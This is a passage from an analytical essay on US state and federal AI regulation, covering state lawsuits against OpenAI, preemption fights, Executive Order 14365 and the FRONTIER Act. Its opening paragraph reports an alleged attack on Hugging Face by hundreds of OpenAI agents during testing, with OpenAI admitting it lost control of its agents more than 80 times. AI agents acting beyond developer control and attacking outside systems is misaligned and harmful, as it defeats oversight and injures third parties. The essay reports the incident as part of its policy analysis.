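The Hugging Face attack is a stronger example. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days. According to Bonta, OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, and has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Consumer law fits awkwardly because the immediate victim was another company rather than a misled customer. Bonta turned to public nuisance, an old doctrine against activities that endanger the community. A court may or may not accept that it covers the testing of AI models.

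Bonta also complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. Fifteen states have jointly demanded more openness from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. An attorney general cannot sue over an incident that nobody has disclosed, which is a good reason to require developers to report incidents. But such a law does not fully solve the problem. California had enacted SB 53, which requires incident reports, the year before the attack, and a company cannot report a breach it has not noticed.

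The lawsuits also create a difficulty for Barkley. Smalley (2026) reports in *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* that Texas wants a court to bar minors from ChatGPT and make OpenAI get approval for new models from a court-appointed expert. These requirements would be a much heavier burden than SB 53, which Barkley told Montana to avoid, and Texas is seeking them under a technology-neutral statute. Eleven states, including Florida, which sued in June, now have cases against OpenAI. If their judges issue different orders, the company will face a patchwork of requirements, all imposed under the kind of law that Barkley wants states to use.

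Rulings in these cases will provide the missing evidence. If judges find that consumer-protection and nuisance law does not cover the conduct, the states will have a strong argument for new statutes. If the states quickly win effective court orders, Barkley's position will look much stronger for harms to consumers, though it would still be weaker for testing accidents that injure strangers.

### When one state sets the standard

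Some opponents accept Longe and Barkley's claim that California can make policy for the whole country, and welcome the result. Caleb Knapp works for the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for federal and state safety laws. In *Congress needs an AI framework now*, Knapp (2026) argues that fears of a 50-state patchwork have little basis in reality, because a few states are setting a "de-facto national standard". California led with SB 53, and Illinois has since enacted a law that builds on California's and New York's work.

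Knapp's reply addresses the patchwork of state laws but not the complaint that voters elsewhere have no say. It is also hard to reconcile with the idea of states as laboratories, because if a few states' rules govern everyone, nobody can compare the results of different approaches.

Congress has overruled a single state's law before. In 2014, Vermont passed a law requiring labels on genetically modified food. Less than a month after it took effect, President Obama signed a law that replaced it with a much weaker national rule. Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude from this case that Congress has reason to step in when a state's rule is unusual, flawed in substance and likely to become the national standard. In 2025 they thought that no AI law met all three conditions. Colorado's act was unusual and open to fair criticism, but it had not spread. Virginia's governor had vetoed a similar bill, and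 Texas had reduced its version to little more than a clarification of existing discrimination law and some limits on government use.

If Knapp is right, California's approach to the largest models has begun to spread, and the argument depends on whether its rule is a bad one. A Texan loses little when SB 53 makes a developer publish its safety plan, and may gain from reading it. A Texan could lose more from a rule that kept a model off the market. In 2025 New York was considering a bill to bar developers from releasing models there that posed an "unreasonable" risk of deadly or very costly incidents. If a state as large as California had adopted such a rule, Barkley's complaint would have been hard to answer.

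Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, also wants AI companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents, and he plans to bring back a bill that would require both. But at the December panel he said the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. On this view, a state standard can work until there is a federal one.

Part of this disagreement is about who ought to decide, which evidence cannot settle. Evidence can show whether a single standard exists. Knapp is right if developers can meet the Illinois law by doing slightly more of what California already requires. But if the two laws call for separate audits or incompatible reports, the laws he describes are the start of a patchwork.

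### Banning first and legislating later

Barkley was willing to preempt state laws before a national rule existed. Longe and Barkley grant that a preemption law might be imperfectly worded but prefer it to fragmentation. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, objected that a moratorium without a federal plan would leave "no ability for states to act, and no national policy as a backstop". His remark appears in the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*. Katie Fry Hester, a Maryland state senator, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a related argument in *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off at the Knees*, that the real alternative to state laws was almost no lasting federal AI law.

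The moratorium also raised a constitutional question. Fu and Phillips-Robins say that, under Supreme Court precedent, Congress may not bar states from legislating in a field unless it also creates a federal scheme that regulates private actors. The leading case is *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), in which the Court struck down a federal ban on states authorising sports betting. A strict reading of the rule would have invalidated the House text, because it placed no duties on AI companies.

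Supporters could have answered by comparing the moratorium to airline deregulation. In 1978 Congress cut back its own airline regulation and barred states from regulating rates, routes and services. The Court in *Murphy* accepted that ban because it gave airlines a federal right to operate free of such state rules. Supporters could have argued that the moratorium gave AI developers a similar right. The comparison is imperfect because airlines remained under substantial federal regulation, and a court could reasonably have accepted or rejected it.

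The practical dispute is over whether state laws help or hinder the passage of a federal law. Fung thinks they hinder it, because members of Congress defend whatever their own states have passed. Five states had comprehensive privacy laws when Congress considered a national privacy bill in 2022. Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, and Governor Newsom objected that it would weaken Californians' protections, and the House never voted on it. By May 2024, when Congress was considering a second bill, 18 states had such laws, and that bill died in committee.

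Fu and Phillips-Robins find that state laws often push Congress to act. Food manufacturers asked for national labels once many states were considering their own, and car makers wanted national emissions standards once New York and Pennsylvania looked likely to follow California. They argue that Congress is most likely to legislate after state rules have begun to conflict but before they become entrenched. The privacy bills may have come too late. They may also have been too weak, since Pelosi and Newsom were objecting to weaker protection and might have supported a stronger bill.

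On this evidence, a moratorium would probably have made a national framework less likely. Companies bargain over federal rules because they fear state ones, and a ban would remove that fear. Fung hopes that a three-year deadline would keep up the pressure, but the precedent that the moratorium's supporters chose suggests otherwise. The Internet Tax Freedom Act began in 1998 as a three-year moratorium, and Congress extended it repeatedly before making it permanent in 2016.

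## Later attempts by Congress and the White House

In the op-ed, Barkley wanted Congress to set one national rule and leave states free to enforce technology-neutral laws. After the moratorium failed in July 2025, its supporters tried again through bills, an executive order and a federal agency. By early December 2026, none of these attempts had produced a statute.

### A waiver bill and the defence bill

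Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025. It would let AI companies apply through the White House science office for temporary waivers from federal regulations. The bill would not displace state law, so a company with a waiver would still have to obey Colorado's law. Barkley's slides for Montana list the bill among the measures to follow, although a state legislature cannot pass a federal bill. He may have meant it as a model for a state programme like Utah's. The bill does not appear to have become law.

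House Republican leaders made a more direct attempt in November. Quinlan (2025) reports in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Steve Scalise, the majority leader, said they wanted to put a ban on enforcing state AI laws into the defence bill. Congress passes a defence bill every year, so members often attach measures that would struggle to pass on their own. The Byrd rule does not apply to the defence bill, but the bill ordinarily needs 60 votes in the Senate.

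Alvarez writes that President Trump backed the idea on social media the next day, 18 November. Trump said the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (quoted in Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*), though a ban on enforcing state laws would not by itself have created one.

Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, called the Republican plan "regressive, unconstitutional, and widely condemned" at a House hearing on chatbots, Common Dreams reported. Some Republicans wanted to let states keep protecting children and preventing fraud, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. Republican leaders dropped the provision in early December.

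That November, the chief economist of CCIA, a technology trade group, estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on CCIA's own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption.

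### What an executive order can do

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, but it could not cancel state laws. The Supremacy Clause gives the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties precedence over state law. An executive order instructs federal officials, and it can bind others only if it draws on a power that the Constitution or Congress has given the president. No statute lets the president set aside state AI laws. Four days after the signing, Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, wrote that "the president does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

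The order therefore works indirectly. It told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court (Arroyo, 2025, *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws*). To win, the task force has to show that a state law conflicts with an existing federal statute or regulation, or violates the Constitution. Showing that the law obstructs the president's goal of a "minimally burdensome" national policy is not enough.

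One constitutional argument is that a state has improperly regulated interstate commerce. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), when it rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the affected farmers were in other states. California's AI rules similarly apply to out-of-state companies that sell there. State laws that force developers to disclose information may be more vulnerable, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech. The order told the secretary of commerce to identify such laws.

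The order also used broadband money as leverage, as Chilson and Smith had suggested to the administration in March. States with "onerous" AI laws would become ineligible for BEAD's "non-deployment" funds, the money left after a state has paid to build its networks. Federal agencies had to look for other grants they could make conditional on a state not passing or not enforcing AI laws. A president has less freedom than Congress to attach such conditions, because an agency can add only those that the law authorizing a grant allows.

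Finally, the order directed two White House advisers to draft a proposal for Congress that would not preempt state laws on child safety, data-centre infrastructure or state governments' own purchases of AI. These exemptions addressed some of the complaints that had helped to defeat the moratorium, but they applied only to the proposal. The task force could still sue over the same kinds of law.

The order left technology-neutral law largely alone, as Barkley had wanted, but it did not come from Congress. Even if the task force won every case, there would be fewer state laws but still no federal standard. The order also did not stop states from legislating. In 2026 Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, signed a broad AI law that CCIA had asked him to veto.

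### Colorado rewrites its law

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 could have provided the first real test of the administration's legal arguments. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and the Justice Department both challenged it in court. On 14 May 2026, before any judge had ruled, Governor Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notice. According to Broadband Breakfast, EPIC complained that the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

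The lawsuits probably added to the pressure on Colorado, but Weiser and Polis had both been uneasy about the act for at least a year. The episode is therefore poor evidence that the order can remove a law a state wants to keep. It also slightly weakens the case for preemption, because Colorado itself replaced the law that critics of state regulation cited most often.

### The institute's letter and the White House framework

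On 28 January 2026, 43 organisations sent Congress a letter, Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), asking it to preempt "certain" state AI laws temporarily while it wrote a national framework. Neil Chilson signed for the Abundance Institute, so the letter represents the institute's position. The James Madison Institute, where Longe works, also signed. Barkley did not sign it, and he has no known public statement on the executive order, the White House framework or the 2026 bills.

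The letter repeats the op-ed's arguments that differing state laws raise prices and that a few states could set the rules for everyone. Its proposed remedy is more cautious. The signatories wanted existing laws to continue and said that a time limit would keep Congress from making the result permanent. However, they did not say how long the pause should last or which state laws it should cover. Blackburn's deal with Cruz had failed over those questions.

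The White House published its proposed framework for Congress on 20 March. It called for a "minimally burdensome national standard", which brought the administration closer to Barkley's request for a national rule made by Congress. The framework was a set of recommendations, so it did not override any state laws. EPIC called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". CCIA welcomed it, though its president, Matt Schruers, warned that an overly restrictive approach could lead to lawsuits.

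### The Federal Trade Commission's theory

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, took up another part of the order. That part told the FTC's chair to use the ban against state laws that require changes to an AI model's "truthful outputs". By this reasoning, a state that makes a developer alter accurate results, perhaps to avoid discrimination, forces the company to deceive its customers.

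On 1 July 2026 the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a policy statement based on this theory. Broadband Breakfast reported that under the draft, federal regulation would override state laws such as Colorado's AI Act wherever they conflict. Colorado had replaced the act seven weeks before the vote.

EPIC replied that the FTC "does not have the authority to preempt state law". EPIC is right about the policy statement, which would only announce how the agency reads existing law. A court could still find that a state law conflicts with the federal ban on deception, but it would not have to accept the FTC's opinion. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court refused to defer to the Food and Drug Administration's claim that its labelling rules overrode state injury suits. The theory itself also looks weak, because a company that openly explains how it adjusted a model has hardly deceived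 anyone. At the end of November the statement was still a proposal.

### The Great American AI Act

Trahan, who had attacked the defence-bill plan, co-sponsored the next attempt. She and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the 2025 moratorium, released the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. It was a 269-page draft for public comment, with three sponsors from each party. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would have blocked for three years any state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still have regulated how people use AI.

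The draft would have overridden a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another California law on watermarks. An explanatory document from Trahan's office said that California, New York and Illinois safety laws for the largest models would be "federalized". Roll Call noted that the draft did not distinguish federalizing laws from preempting them. Laws on companion chatbots would have survived, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*.

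Unlike the moratorium, the draft would have replaced the state laws with federal duties. Developers of the largest models would have had to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk if their annual revenue exceeded $500 million. The draft defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage. Violations could have cost up to $1 million a day.

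State attorneys general could have helped enforce the federal rules. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) compared this arrangement to the Clean Air Act. The comparison is fair for enforcement, but that act also lets California set stricter standards, and the draft would not have allowed that for AI development.

The Institute for Law & AI contrasted the draft with the moratorium, which would have replaced state laws with "essentially nothing". It still opposed the draft as written but thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft turned a floor into a federal ceiling.

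The bill's sponsors faced opposition from left and right. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports that Massachusetts advocacy groups wrote to Trahan on 17 June asking her to reconsider the three-year freeze. They argued that regulators were already falling behind the technology. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called federal preemption a "non-starter".

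### The FRONTIER Act

The same six sponsors introduced a narrower bill on 23 July, as Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) announced. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, concerns "frontier" models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer's duties grow with its size, and larger developers must also meet the duties of smaller ones:

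| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained a frontier model or begun to | Publish a report on each new model's abilities and risks; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an independent auditor every year |
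| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Submit to continuing assessment by a federally licensed outside organisation |

The secretary of commerce could also suspend work on a model, or its use, after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last up to 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after a new finding.

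Section 9(b) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bar states from adopting or enforcing any law that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage those risks, and incident reporting. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) says the clause is aimed at laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Section 9 has no expiry date, whereas the June draft's ban would have ended after three years.

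Four savings clauses follow. A state could still:

- enforce generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers;
- regulate the businesses and people who use AI, including through consumer-protection, civil-rights and privacy law, as long as it places no duties on developers about building, testing or releasing models;
- protect minors from harms that arise from the use of AI;
- set rules for its own government's purchase and use of AI.

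A state law has to fit only one of these clauses to survive. The moratorium's wording was unclear on whether one was enough. The attorneys general could therefore continue their consumer-protection suits against OpenAI. The bill also avoids most of the constitutional doubt about the moratorium, because it regulates companies directly instead of only forbidding states to act.

The FRONTIER Act would address much of the op-ed's complaint about California by replacing state safety rules for the largest models with one federal standard. It would do little about the patchwork of laws on hiring and lending. New York City could still require bias audits of hiring software, because those audits do not concern catastrophic risk. Utah could keep its rules for mental-health chatbots, which Barkley recommended to Montana and which the moratorium would probably have blocked.

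The bill would displace SB 53 and the RAISE Act, both laws Barkley told Montana to avoid. But the replacement federal duties would include outside assessment and possibly an emergency shutdown. They would also start at a computing threshold, a kind of rule he criticised in his 2025 essay on computational liberty.

The wording of Section 9 could be disputed in court. A company might read "new" obligations to mean any that go beyond federal law, while a state might argue that the word protects laws already in force. The sponsors' summary supports the company's reading, since it names existing statutes as targets.

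The bill also defines a developer very broadly, as anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, even for internal use, unless they only deploy it. This matters little for disclosure and audits, because the bill defines catastrophic risk in terms of frontier models. But the part on incident reporting covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" of any size. If a hospital trained its own small diagnostic model and the state required it to report the model's safety failures, the bill might block that requirement without putting a federal one in its place. The state could argue that the heading refers to "frontier AI" and that the hospital is also a user, but a clearer definition would avoid the dispute.

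In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the bill still preempted state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

### From a ceiling to a floor

On 1 September, Trahan was still urging the House Energy and Commerce Committee to take up the bill, according to Whitford (2026) in *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House*. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September.

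On 19 November, after Democrats had won control of the next House, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act. The new version replaces the ceiling with floor preemption, which would override only state laws less protective than the bill. Trahan said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service, but she had not published it by 29 November. It is unclear whether Obernolte, a longtime advocate of preemption, accepts the change.

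A floor would not create the single national rule that Longe and Barkley asked for, because California could still require more than Congress did. It would also be hard to decide which state laws count as more protective. A state law might require faster incident reports than the federal law but cover fewer kinds of incident. Unless the bill specifies who decides, companies and states would have to argue such cases in court.

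The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. A Democratic House could then pass a version with a floor, but the Senate would ordinarily need 60 votes to take it up. Trump, who wants a light national standard, could veto it. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) sees the veto as an opening for milder regulation. Democrats have little reason to accept a ceiling unless it comes with strong federal duties. While the two sides negotiate, the states can keep enforcing their laws except where a court stops them.
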